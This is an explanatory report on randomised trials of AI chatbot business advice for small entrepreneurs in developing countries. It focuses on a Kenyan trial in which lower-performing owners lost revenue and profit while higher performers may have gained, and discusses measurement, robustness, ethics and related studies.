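# Unequal harms from AI business advice to small entrepreneurs in developing countries

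## Small firms, business advice and how its effects are measured

Since 2023, researchers, charities and technology companies have begun to offer free business advice by chatbot to people who run very small firms in poor and middle-income countries. A milk seller, for example, can type a question about how to keep customers after a supplier raises prices and get a list of suggestions within seconds. Such a chatbot, called an AI adviser here, answers open-ended questions about the business using a large language model, a program that generates text. It is not clear whether the advice leaves owners better off. In a randomised trial in Kenya, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found no average effect on revenue and profit distinguishable from zero. It found that revenue and profit fell by nearly 10% among owners who had been doing worse beforehand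 and may have risen by over 15% among those who had been doing better.

### The owner and the money

A microenterprise is a very small firm, usually one self-employed owner with few or no paid workers. *Training Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on business training, reports that the most common firm in developing countries is an owner working alone. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that almost 90% of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work in businesses with fewer than ten people, and that more than half of all workers there are self-employed. Most people in these small businesses work in farming, retail or hospitality.

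Such a firm might make a profit of $50 to $100 a month, the range McKenzie and colleagues use to work out what a gain in profit is worth. Profits vary widely between owners. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, an earlier version of the Kenyan study, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) report monthly profits before the trial of about $15 near the bottom of their sample and about $340 near the top. An owner's income also varies from month to month with the weather, the power supply and suppliers' prices.

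Small firms often keep few records. One simplified training course taught owners to keep household and business cash in two separate drawers and to write an IOU whenever money moved between them, which suggests that many owners start without separating the two. Owners also have little to fall back on. If a business that makes $100 a month loses a tenth of its profit, its owner loses $10. Caribou's *WhatsApp and Women's Livelihoods*, a study of India, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, defines its poorest group as people living on less than about $2.15 a day, and at that level $10 would cover more than four days' living for one person.

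### Why advice is scarce and a chatbot appeals

Owners like these rarely have anyone to ask for business advice. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, the AEA RCT Registry plan for a trial still running in Tanzania, lists crowded local markets, little capital and poor access to managerial advice among their difficulties. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article by the researchers behind the Kenyan trial, says the most effective help tends to be hands-on consulting, individual mentoring and in-person networking, which are expensive and hard to provide to large numbers of owners.

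Classroom training is cheaper and raises profits by about a tenth on average, but it is still expensive relative to owners' incomes. McKenzie and colleagues cite an average cost of $177 per participant for a course of five to seven days, or roughly two to three and a half months of profit for the firm described above. Participants typically pay about a tenth of that, and others cover the rest. The MIT Solve page for *MYPE AsesorIA*, a Peruvian non-profit's project, cites an estimate that governments and aid agencies spend at least $1 billion a year to train four to five million owners.

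A chatbot looks cheap compared with those sums. MAIA's *AI business coaching*, the website of an AI coach for small firms, puts human coaching at hundreds of dollars per participant and its own service at cents per user per month. These are the provider's own figures, and they leave out the cost of building the service. But the World Bank gives a running cost of about $5 per student for Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message, so a running cost of a few dollars per user is plausible. At $5 per user, the $1 billion that now trains four or five million owners would reach 200 million.

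The other attraction of WhatsApp is that the owners already have it. Caribou found it on the phones of 94% of mobile internet users in its four countries. Otis and colleagues chose it for their adviser because messages cost less than SMS and nearly 90% of people in Kenya use it. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Meta's New AI Business Tools Skip WhatsApp* that 93% of African prompts to Meta's AI come through WhatsApp, which Meta owns. In June 2026, Meta was rolling out an AI agent for businesses worldwide on WhatsApp and other apps, according to Hale (2026) in *Meta's AI Business Agent is a small and medium businesses guru*. Charities are building their own AI tools. Educate!, which trains young people to start businesses, began work in 2025 on a coach for WhatsApp and SMS to which users report their sales and expenses each day.

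### How the chatbot produces an answer

A language model is a program containing a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which its developer adjusts by having the program predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. When an owner sends a message, the program calculates which pieces of text are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete. It has no information about the shop beyond what the owner or the developer has supplied. The developer supplies some of it through a system prompt, standing instructions that the program processes along with every conversation, so two advisers built on the same model can behave quite differently. In Kenya the researchers used GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in March 2023, and wrote a system prompt about Kenyan firms with limited resources. With this prompt, answers to questions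 about raising money suggested friends, family or a *chama*, an informal savings group, instead of the venture capital that the model might otherwise have mentioned. The prompt also called for three to five practical suggestions per answer, each with an explanation, and let the owner type a number to hear more about one of them.

### How many owners use AI

Estimates of AI use among small businesses in developing countries range from 3% to 82%, mostly because the surveys reached different groups. The highest estimate comes from *Adopted not embedded* (Malik, Naz and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 3,072 women entrepreneurs. All of them were active online, and nearly two thirds had post-secondary education. The World Bank's *How AI travels* covers investor-backed firms, which are even less typical of small businesses. The survey in the World Bank's 2026 flagship report covers formal firms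 with five or more workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. Caribou came closer to the typical owner by asking women who already used WhatsApp for work whether they used AI for business.

Microsoft has estimated AI use across whole populations, and Citizen Digital's *Kenya leads AI use in East Africa, but still below global average* reports Microsoft's figures for Kenya. These figures need careful interpretation because they depend on an adjustment for phone use. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains that Microsoft observes use mainly on Windows desktops and tablets and scales the numbers up to include phones, which matters most in countries where people go online by phone.

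| Population | Date | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women entrepreneurs active online, low- and middle-income countries | 2026 | 82% | Malik and colleagues |
| Investor-backed firms, emerging markets | June 2025 | about 40% | World Bank |
| Formal firms with five or more workers, six countries | 2026 | about 20% (chatbots only) | World Bank |
| Working-age population, Kenya | second half of 2025 | 8.1% | Citizen Digital |
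| Women using WhatsApp for work, India | June 2025 | 9% | Caribou |
| Women using WhatsApp for work, Kenya | June 2025 | 3% | Caribou |

Among small formal firms, rich countries are ahead by less than one might expect. In the US, 24% of firms with five to 19 workers had used a chatbot, compared with 17% in the six developing countries. The gap is much larger across whole populations, since low-income countries account for under 1% of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). Paper bookkeeping does not seem to be the obstacle, as 21% of the Nigerian firms that keep mainly handwritten records use AI in some form.

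None of these figures covers microenterprises as a whole, and Caribou's are a year and a half old. At a cautious guess, only a small minority of microenterprise owners used AI for business in mid-2025, and the share has grown since.

### What a randomised trial compares

Surveys of users cannot establish whether AI helps them. Malik and colleagues found that 45% of women who used AI for bookkeeping, finance or operations reported higher sales or revenue, compared with 25% of AI users who did not use it for those tasks. AI may have raised sales, or owners of growing firms may have more reason to try it on their accounts. Following the same owners over time does not solve the problem, because business may improve for everyone. MAIA, which compared its users before and after, notes that without a comparison group the design measures change, not causal impact.

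In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool by chance. For example, the plan for J-PAL's *AI Saathi* pilot in Pakistan is to divide 200 women at random into four groups of 50, which receive business advice, emotional support, both, or neither. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in skill, schooling and ambition, apart from chance differences. If their profits later differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is the likely cause.

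Economists write this with two quantities for each owner. Y(1) is the profit the owner would earn with access to the tool, and Y(0) is the profit the same owner would earn over the same months without it. The effect on that owner is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe, since each owner lives through only one of the two. The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over everyone in the sample:

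E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average. Random assignment makes this quantity measurable. Owners with access reveal the average of Y(1), owners without it reveal the average of Y(0), and subtracting one from the other gives an estimate of the effect. The estimate concerns the offer of the tool, so owners who never open the chatbot still count in the treated group. It also assumes that one owner's access leaves the others' profits alone. If a treated stallholder wins customers from an untreated neighbour, the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

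Receiving any help at all might prompt owners to reflect on their business or give the positive answers researchers seem to want. Otis and colleagues therefore gave their control group business guides from the International Labour Organization. Based on earlier research, they expected owners to make little use of the guides.

### Why profit is hard to measure

Trials of microenterprises mostly rely on what owners tell surveyors. Owners who keep no written accounts have to estimate last month's profit from memory, after the household has already spent part of it. The resulting errors, combined with real swings in business, make small effects hard to detect.

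Researchers describe the size of an effect in standard deviations (s.d.), which measure how widely an outcome varies around its average. This gives them a common unit when an outcome isn't measured in money. The Kenyan trial used standard deviations because its main outcome was an index that combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit. If profits average $80 a month and their standard deviation is also $80, an effect of 0.1 s.d. is $8 a month, or 10% of average profit.

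A trial can easily miss an effect of that size. If researchers split N owners evenly between treatment and control and survey them once, the standard error of the estimated effect (its typical chance error) is about 2/√N standard deviations (s.d.). With 640 owners, the number in the Kenyan trial, the standard error is 0.08 s.d., and the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.16 s.d. either side of the estimate. Such a trial would miss a true effect of 0.1 s.d. about three times in four. The interval widens to 0.22 s.d. either side for the effect within one half of the sample, and to 0.31 s.d. for the difference between the two halves' effects.

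Researchers can get more precise estimates by surveying firms more often. Otis and colleagues surveyed owners three times before the trial and four times after it began. They pooled the later rounds and adjusted for each owner's earlier performance, which removes much of the lasting difference between a $15 firm and a $340 firm. Wide intervals are still normal in this field. McKenzie and colleagues describe a trial of simplified training with 1,193 firms in the Dominican Republic. The estimated effect was a gain of 4.9%, with an interval from a loss of 14.6% to a gain of 24.4%, so the result is compatible with no effect, a large loss or a large gain.

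### Averages, groups and three meanings of harm

An average can be close to zero because the tool does nothing, or because it helps some owners and hurts others. To tell these apart, researchers estimate the same quantity within a group:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | group]

The bar means "among owners in this group". In the Kenyan trial, low performers are owners whose business performance was below the median before the trial, and high performers are those above it. The labels show only how owners ranked against each other at that time, not how talented they are. Economists call an effect heterogeneous when it differs between groups.

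An invented example has two halves of equal size:

| Group | Monthly profit without the tool | Monthly profit with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | $40 | $36 | −$4 |
| High performers | $120 | $124 | +$4 |
| Everyone | $80 | $80 | $0 |

The average effect is exactly zero, but the low performers lost $4, a tenth of their income, while the high performers gained $4, about 3% of theirs. The effects cancel out in dollars but not as percentages of income. Each group's effect is also an average, so some low performers in the table may have gained while others lost more than $4.

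People use the word "harm" for three different things. The first is an income lower than the owner would have had without the tool, like the fall from $40 to $36. The second is a smaller gain than others get. If low performers had risen from $40 to $42 and high performers from $120 to $132, the tool would have helped the poorer owners less, but it would not have made them poorer. The third is a wider gap between firms, which can appear even when everyone gains at the same rate. For example, adding 10% to both $40 and $120 widens the gap from $80 to $88.

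A gap can also open between owners who use AI and owners who do not. Malik and colleagues warn of a "two-speed AI economy" among women's businesses, and Kolade, Egbetokun and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the informal economy*, consider the risk that informal microenterprises fall further behind. Wider access is a sensible response if the problem is lack of access, but it would spread the harm if the advice itself makes some owners poorer. A government cannot tell which problem it faces from a widening gap alone. It needs to compare low performers who have the tool with low performers who do not.

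## What an AI adviser did to revenue and profit in Kenya

Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke, Solène Delecourt, David Holtz and Rembrand Koning, researchers at American business schools, ran the Kenyan trial. Between May and November 2023 they surveyed 640 owners of small firms, gave 322 of them an AI adviser on WhatsApp and sent the other 318 links to business guides. They found stronger evidence that low performers lost income than that high performers gained.

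### Recruitment, assignment and follow-up

Otis and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a Kenyan research organisation, and recruited business owners through Facebook advertisements for a paid survey. They deliberately left AI out of the advertisements because mentioning it might have attracted AI enthusiasts and prompted owners in the control group to look for a chatbot of their own.

Owners had to complete three surveys, two in June and one in early August, before anyone received business advice. The researchers used these surveys to record revenue and profit, and to drop people who did not run a business, who ignored an instruction to name orange as their favourite colour, or whose figures made no sense, such as a weekly profit higher than their monthly profit. Payment rose from 30 shillings for the first survey to 200 shillings (about $1.30) for each of the last four, which gave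 owners a reason to stay in the study.

The researchers then sorted owners into eight blocks by gender and quartile of earlier performance, and randomly assigned the owners in each block to groups. Owners in the AI group took a short online introduction, which warned that the advice could be wrong, and could then send as many messages as they liked. At least 275 of the 322 owners in this group used the adviser. Half of those users sent about nine messages or fewer, counting the single digits they typed to hear more about a suggestion. Both groups got reminders to use what they had received, but only one owner in the trial mentioned the guides when describing changes to the business.

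Four more surveys followed between early September and late October. Of the 640 owners, 634 answered at least one and 622 (97%) answered all four. Of the 18 who missed at least one, 11 were in the AI group and seven in the control group. Leaving them out hardly changes the estimates.

### Who took part

The median owner was 26 years old and had been in business for a year. Just over half of the owners had finished college, and another 37% had started it. Two thirds were men. The businesses seem more typical than their owners. About two thirds sold food or clothing or were farms, 64% had no employees, and the median monthly profit was 14,000 shillings, or about $90. A fifth of the owners lived in Nairobi, and the rest were spread across 43 other counties.

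"Low performer" therefore means an owner in the lower half of a young, well-educated group that uses Facebook and passes attention checks. Such an owner may still be poor. Many businesses in the lower half made less than $65 a month, about what someone living on $2.15 a day spends, although a young graduate may also have other income or family support.

The trial does not show how the adviser would affect poorer owners outside the sample, such as a 50-year-old market trader who left school at 12, because it included too few people like her. If it takes schooling to tell good advice from bad, she could lose more than the low performers in the trial did. But she may also have sold the same goods to the same customers for 20 years, while 61% of the owners in the trial had been in business for a year or less, and that experience could make her quicker to dismiss a bad suggestion. She might also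 never open the chatbot, in which case it would neither help nor harm her.

### The main estimates

After the AI group got the adviser, its owners reported an average monthly profit of 25,987 shillings, compared with 25,699 in the control group, a difference of less than $2. Average profit had risen by 37% in the AI group and by 28% in the control group, so anyone who tracked only the AI group would have credited the adviser with the whole 37% increase. Likewise, a low performer with the adviser may have earned more in October than in June and still count as having lost income, because the loss is measured against the control group.

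For the combined index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit, Otis and colleagues gave these estimates in their 2024 working paper:

| Group | Effect of access (s.d.) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.007 |
| High performers | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.07 |
| High minus low | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.013 |

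The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the adviser had no effect. (The working paper has −0.06 as the lower end of the last interval. This looks like a misprint, since the standard error of 0.107 gives +0.06.)

The estimated gain for high performers is twice the size of the estimated loss for low performers, but the evidence for the loss is stronger. The confidence interval for the loss is entirely below zero, while the interval for the gain includes zero. Profits vary much more among high performers. An owner who usually makes $400 a month can make $300 less in a bad month, but an owner who usually makes $50 can't. Chance therefore affects the high performers' average far more, and the standard error of their estimate is about three times as large.

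Otis and colleagues converted the two effects into a loss of about 8% and a gain of about 15%. They multiplied each effect by the outcome's standard deviation and divided by the outcome's average before the trial. For all four measures, the percentage gain is 1.9 times the percentage loss, the same ratio as between the two effects in standard deviations. This would be unlikely unless they had used the same average for both groups, so the 8% appears to be a share of what the average owner in the whole sample made, or about 1,600 shillings ($10) of monthly profit.

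Low performers made much less than that average. An owner who made a profit of 8,000 shillings a month and lost 1,600 would have lost a fifth of it. High performers made more than the average, so their gain was less than 15% of their own earnings. If the published figure of nearly 10% was calculated the same way, it too understates the share of their own earnings that low performers lost.

By the same conversion, the interval runs from a loss of about 13% to a loss of about 3% for low performers, from a loss of 2% to a gain of 33% for high performers, and from a loss of 5% to a gain of 14% for everyone together. The last interval includes the average gain of about a tenth from classroom training, so the trial does not show that the adviser had no average effect. The researchers did rule out a large average gain, of 0.26 s.d. or more, which is the smallest effect that an earlier experiment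 with AI on writing tasks could reliably detect.

When revenue and profit are measured separately, the estimated loss among low performers is larger for profit (about 0.11 s.d.) than for revenue (about 0.06 s.d.). Among high performers, the gain is clearest in monthly revenue, at 0.29 s.d., and less clear in profit.

### How the figures moved between drafts

Otis and colleagues have released at least four versions of their results, the first in December 2023, a few weeks after the last survey. They revised the 2024 figures in a later preprint, and the revised figures were close to the final ones. The version to cite is *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*.

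| Version | Low performers | High performers | Gap (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, December 2023 | roughly 10% worse | just over 20% better | not in the abstract |
| Working paper, 2024 | about 8% worse | about 15% better | 0.27 |
| Later preprint | nearly 10% worse | may be over 15% better | nearly 0.25 |
| *Management Science* | nearly 10% worse | may be over 15% better | over 0.20 |

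The estimated loss has stayed between 8% and 10% in every version of the paper. The estimated gain fell by about a quarter after the first draft, and the researchers later added "may have" to their description of it. They omit those words in their article for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, where they write that AI boosted revenue and profit by 15% among the better performers. Columbia Business School, where Holtz teaches, also describes gains of more than 15% without that qualification.

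The researchers' explanation for why low performers did worse changed more than their estimates did. In the first draft, they concluded that low performers had asked for help with much harder problems. They later dropped this explanation and pointed to which suggestions owners chose to carry out. Both explanations came from exploratory reading of the chat logs and survey answers, while random assignment directly supports the income estimates. It therefore makes sense to trust the finding that low performers lost money more than any explanation of why.

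### Chance, outliers and the choice of scale

In August 2023, before assigning anyone to a group, Otis and colleagues registered a plan to look for different effects along three characteristics: earlier performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT. This guarded against splitting the sample in so many ways that they would eventually find a subgroup the programme seemed to harm. The plan did not include the exact equation, and the researchers describe splitting at the median as their way of implementing it. A median split is the obvious choice, however, so they had little room to search for a split that gave a more favourable result.

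Otis and colleagues also corrected the four main estimates in the published version for the number of tests. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which raises p-values to limit the expected share of false positives among results called significant. The corrected p-value is 0.02 for the loss among low performers, 0.02 for the gap and 0.09 for the gain among high performers. The loss and the gap are significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the gain is not.

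Owners tend to recover after a bad spell and slip back after a good one, which could also distort results when they are split by earlier performance. This happens in the control group too, so it cancels out when the researchers compare low performers who had the adviser with low performers who did not.

The choice of scale is more troublesome. A few very high earners can dominate an average, so the researchers capped the largest values. The main estimates cap the top 1%. The plan also listed a version that caps the top 5%, and versions of both on a "log-like" scale, where what counts is roughly the percentage change in an owner's income. The 2024 working paper has all of them:

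| Effect (s.d.) | Main estimate | Top 5% capped | Log-like scale, top 1% capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.13 (−0.22 to −0.04) | −0.10 (−0.28 to 0.08) |
| High performers | +0.19 | +0.10 (−0.08 to 0.28) | +0.05 (−0.10 to 0.20) |
| High minus low | 0.27 | 0.23 (0.02 to 0.42) | 0.14 (−0.09 to 0.37) |

Capping the top 5% of values cuts the gain for high performers almost in half, which suggests that a good part of the gain came from a few owners with very large incomes. The loss among low performers remains. On the log-like scale, the loss, the gain and the gap between the two groups are all statistically indistinguishable from zero.

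The researchers set the log-like results aside for two reasons. One is technical. The transformation they used, the inverse hyperbolic sine, replaces an income y with

log(y + √(y² + 1))

which behaves like an ordinary logarithm for large incomes but, unlike a logarithm, also works when y is zero. The trouble is how much weight it puts on the zeros. Suppose one owner's profit halves from 10,000 shillings to 5,000 and another's falls from 10,000 to nothing. Measured in shillings, the second fall counts about 14 times as much as the first. Measured in thousands of shillings, it counts only about four times as much, although nothing about the businesses has changed. Zeros made up only about 1% of the answers, but in the log-like index they sit more than five standard deviations below the average, and a handful of such values can swamp everything else.

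This is a good reason to distrust the log-like estimates. Their other reason is that they wanted to study gaps between owners, which are easier to interpret in shillings than in percentages. That is fair for a study of inequality, but it is less convincing if the question is whether the adviser made poor people poorer, since a household that lives on its shop's takings feels a loss as a share of income. Poisson regression and some other methods can estimate percentage effects without this problem with zeros, and a result from one of them would have been useful. The log-like estimate for low performers is about as large as the main estimate and points the same way, but it is far too imprecise to confirm the main result.

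As a further check, the researchers used machine learning to predict from an owner's characteristics how much the adviser would help. They repeatedly split the sample in two, trained a program on one part and tested its predictions on the other. Owners whose predicted benefit was below the median lost 0.27 s.d. on average (interval −0.43 to −0.12), while those above the median gained 0.35 s.d. (0.14 to 0.56). High performers were 34 percentage points more common in the group with above-median predictions.

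This makes it less likely that the split is an accident of where the researchers drew the line. But it uses the same owners and survey answers, so it is not a second trial. It also shows that earlier performance is a rough guide to who gets hurt. With equal halves, a 34-point difference means that about a third of the owners in the losing group were high performers.

The pattern is unlikely to have arisen because high performers with the adviser took customers from low performers nearby. That would have produced a gain and a loss even if the advice itself had harmed nobody, but the owners were too far apart for it to happen often. Only two trades in any county had more than 20 owners from the trial. These were food and clothing in Nairobi, a city of over four million people. The chatbot also answered only phone numbers on the researchers' list, so owners in the control group could not use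 it.

### Two months of self-reported income

Owners reported every figure in the trial themselves. They knew whether they had the adviser, and some may have given rosier answers out of gratitude. That would make the adviser look better than it was, so it cannot explain the loss among low performers. Better bookkeeping could explain some of the loss, because owners whom the adviser taught to count their costs properly would report lower profits even if they earned the same as before. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, because low performers with the adviser also reported lower revenue, which was counted before any expenses.

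The researchers asked owners to enter zero in the surveys if all their businesses had closed. Between 1% and 2% did so in the first follow-up and about 1% in the later ones. There was no clear difference between the groups, so the loss came from businesses that stayed open but earned less.

Half of the chatbot's users sent it nine messages or fewer, but it could still have cost people a tenth of their income if one message was enough to prompt a price cut that lasted for weeks. The true loss may well be nearer the low end of the interval, though, because trials of this size that reach statistical significance tend to overstate effects. When the true effect is small, the result is significant only if chance makes the estimate larger.

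The follow-up was short, at roughly two and a half months according to Columbia Business School and two according to the working paper. The first of the four surveys captured little of the adviser's effect on monthly figures, because owners answered it in early September about the previous 30 days and nobody had the chatbot until late August. Results from such a short period could understate or overstate the longer-term effects. An owner who advertises or stocks a new product spends the money at once but may see the sales later, so some of the loss could be temporary. An owner who cuts prices may keep the new customers, or may find that neighbours cut their prices too. Otis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe longer-term effects.

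### Gender and earlier use of ChatGPT

The effect did not clearly differ by gender or by weekly ChatGPT use before the trial, the other two characteristics in the plan. In the 2024 working paper, the effect for women is 0.13 s.d. lower than for men, with an interval from 0.35 lower to 0.09 higher. For owners who already used ChatGPT every week, it is 0.02 s.d. lower than for the rest, with an interval from 0.26 lower to 0.22 higher. Both intervals include, or come close to including, differences as large as the one between low and high performers. The trial had too few owners to show that women fare as well as men, so a programme that serves mostly women should not assume that they do.

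The published figures also conflict on how many owners had used ChatGPT before. Otis and colleagues list 36% as weekly users in the table that compares the two groups at the start. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the same researchers write that 80% had never used ChatGPT or any other generative AI tool. The two shares total 116%, so they cannot both describe the full sample.

The 36% figure is better documented than the 80% figure. It appears in both the working paper and the published appendix, and the planned test of ChatGPT use depends on it. But it is remarkably high for mid-2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, even for young graduates recruited on Facebook. Some owners may have misunderstood the question. If the 36% is right, over a third of the control group already had an AI adviser of a kind, and the trial measured what a tailored adviser added. If the 80% is right,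 the trial mostly compared beginners with people who had no AI at all, and the comparison between weekly users and everyone else is not very informative.

### Ethics and conflicts of interest

The researchers had ethical approval from the University of California, Berkeley, but they write that the harm to low performers "gave us pause". They defend the trial mainly on the grounds of equipoise, the principle that an experiment is fair when nobody knows beforehand which group will do better. Earlier studies suggested that an adviser might help, but no one had tested its effect on the income of small firms in a country like Kenya. Without a trial, they argue, people would have had to guess, and a wrong guess could have denied a useful tool to millions of owners or spread a harmful one among them. They add that participants had consented and could stop using the chatbot at any time.

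This is a convincing case for having run the trial, but it is less useful for deciding what the researchers owed low performers afterwards. Freedom to stop protects people only if they can tell that the advice is costing them money, and an owner whose profits swing from month to month would struggle to notice a 10% drop. The researchers do not discuss compensation. An owner who completed every survey earned 980 shillings, a little over $6, while the average low performer with the adviser lost about $10 a month.

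By the time the paper appeared in *Management Science*, Otis and Holtz were paid contractors for OpenAI, whose model they had tested. Holtz also held shares in several technology startups, some of which sell generative AI products, and had received a research gift from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The authors state that none of this affected the study. Such ties might encourage good news about chatbots, so they give little reason to doubt the reported loss, but somewhat more reason to be cautious about the reported gain and about optimistic remarks on what a better version could do.

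Holtz told Columbia Business School that the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from something likely to help the overwhelming majority of people. In the working paper, the authors had suggested that a better system prompt, further training of the model or more help for owners might reduce or reverse the loss. The trial used only one version of the adviser and did not test any of these changes.

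GPT-4 is now several model generations old. A current model might ask more about the shop before answering and offer fewer generic suggestions, or it might make a poor suggestion sound more convincing. The market has also changed since 2023, when an owner with an AI adviser had few competitors who used one. Otis and colleagues expect that wide use could spread good practices among firms, or could lead many of them to make the same changes and lose their profits to competition.

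## Whether other trials of AI assistance show the same split

Nobody appears to have published a second trial that gave owners of very small firms an open-ended AI adviser and compared the incomes of low and high performers, so the Kenyan result has been neither repeated nor contradicted. Most other trials gave AI to people doing one particular job, such as answering customers or writing a report, and the weakest workers usually gained the most. A few studies measured effects on firms, but they looked at AI inside an online shop or at training courses, not at an adviser on its own.

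### Weaker workers gain most on narrow tasks

Most early studies found that AI assistance helped weaker performers more. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. In an experiment with 444 college-educated professionals, ChatGPT raised the quality of written work by about 0.45 standard deviations, and those who wrote worst without it gained more. Among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, the lower-performing half improved by about 43% and the upper half by 17% on tasks that suited the AI. When a company gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents, they solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents solved 30–34% more, while the most experienced agents hardly changed. Marsheck, in *AI for social good*, an overview from the research network J-PAL, adds that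 the quality of the stronger agents' work fell slightly. The customer-support study was not a randomised trial, but the other two were.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later randomised test at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year.

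Across all agents, the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale and made no difference to how often customers came back with the same problem. The split by earlier performance was nearly the reverse of the Kenyan one. Ratings rose by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents who had the lowest ratings beforehand, but fell by 0.28 points among the top fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant led the best agents to spend more time in other chats, which left customers waiting.

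However, the estimate for the bottom fifth looks too large. The researchers ranked agents on one month of ratings, about 33 per agent. As with the Kenyan owners, some of those ranked lowest will have had a bad spell and would probably have recovered without AI. In the AI group, the bottom fifth's average rating rose by 0.80 points. If part of that rise was recovery, the effect of the AI should be smaller than 0.80, but the estimate is 0.81. Either the bottom fifth of the control group did not recover at all, or the analysis did not fully subtract its recovery. The same problem would exaggerate the loss at the top, where some agents will have had a good spell and would probably have declined without AI.

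The direction is still believable. Chats became 5.7% shorter for agents in the bottom fifth and did not clearly change for those in the top two fifths, and the researchers had not ranked agents by chat length. Agents in the bottom fifth also used the assistant in 39% of their chats, compared with 18% for the top fifth.

Cruces and colleagues ran an experiment in Argentina in late 2025 with a task closer to business advice. They gave 1,174 adults an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information about a business problem. Participants had to write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution, and some had an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Among participants without the assistant, those who had completed more than half of a college degree or similar course scored 0.55 s.d. higher than those with less schooling. The gap was 0.14 s.d. among participants who had the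 assistant, about a quarter as large.

Participants then answered further questions about the same problem without the assistant. The less educated group kept a small part of its gain, about 0.17 standard deviations, but the gap between the education groups among people who had used AI widened again to 0.20 standard deviations. Heavy users of the assistant tended to score well on the main task even if they put in little effort themselves. On the unassisted questions, heavy users did much better only if they had also put effort into the task.

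Some studies have found that stronger performers gain more from AI. Cruces and colleagues also cite a university debating competition in which more able participants gained more, and data on more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. Three earlier company trials with 4,867 developers had found larger gains for less experienced developers, so results can differ even within one occupation.

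### How a narrow task differs from running a firm

The Argentine participants worked on a business problem, and those with less schooling gained the most, so the subject matter alone cannot explain why low performers lost income in Kenya. A more likely reason is what the person has to do before and after the AI answers.

In the Argentine experiment, the researchers chose the problem and supplied the facts needed to solve it. The written reply was the finished product, so nobody had to carry out the proposal and see whether sales improved. AI can easily narrow the gap between weak and strong writers in this setting, because a weak writer can submit a good reply by handing most of the work to the assistant.

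An owner has to do more than get an answer from the chatbot to profit from it. She first has to decide what to ask, and she may ask about advertising when her real problem is an expensive supplier. She then has to choose among several suggestions, pay for the change and carry it out. The result also depends on customers and competitors whom neither she nor the chatbot can observe well. A better-informed owner could get more out of the same answer at each of these steps.

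Customer support is also more repetitive. Alibaba could train its assistant on past chats and order details because thousands of customers have the same trouble with a refund. Such an assistant can pass on what good agents already do, which is how Ni and colleagues interpret the older customer-support study. Alibaba's rules also limit the damage from a poor suggestion by restricting which remedies an agent may offer, whereas no rule stops a shopkeeper from cutting her prices below cost.

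This explanation fits the results, but no trial has tested it by giving the same people both kinds of help. The Kenyan trial also differed from the others in its country, participants, AI model and outcome measures. A customer's rating or a grader's score depends on the quality of a text, but profit also depends on many other things. If the Kenyan researchers had only asked graders to score the owners' business plans, low performers might well have appeared to benefit.

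### Studies that measured firms

The largest tests of AI in business come from a retail platform that connects small sellers with customers around the world, mostly in countries other than the seller's own. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed seven experiments run there between September 2023 and June 2024. In each, the platform added AI to one part of its business, such as search or advertising. Six experiments compared shoppers who got the AI version with shoppers who got the usual one, and the seventh compared products.

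A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%, compared with an automatic message saying that no customer service was available. AI that interpreted search queries raised sales by 2.9%, and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2.1%. Personalised phone notifications had no clear effect on sales. Products with AI-written titles in Google advertisements sold 4.5% less than products with the sellers' own titles. That difference could be due to chance, but the advertisements with AI-written titles also drew fewer views and clicks. Fang and colleagues think the AI left out words that shoppers look for.

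The researchers could compare small and large sellers in only three of the seven experiments: search, notifications and advertisement titles. The estimates often favoured smaller and newer sellers, but most of the differences were statistically insignificant. That is weak evidence that AI helped both groups equally. Even with all sellers combined, the 95% confidence interval for the search experiment runs from almost zero to nearly 6%, so there was little chance of detecting a difference between two groups. The chatbot, which had the biggest effect, served only customers buying the platform's own goods.

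None of these experiments tested advice, because the platform decided where to use AI and sellers did not have to ask it anything or act on its suggestions. The experiments do show that a small seller can benefit from AI that does a defined job well, such as filling in a missing product description. In the English-language part of the product description experiment, sales rose by 6.5% for products that previously had fewer than 50 words of description and did not clearly change for the rest.

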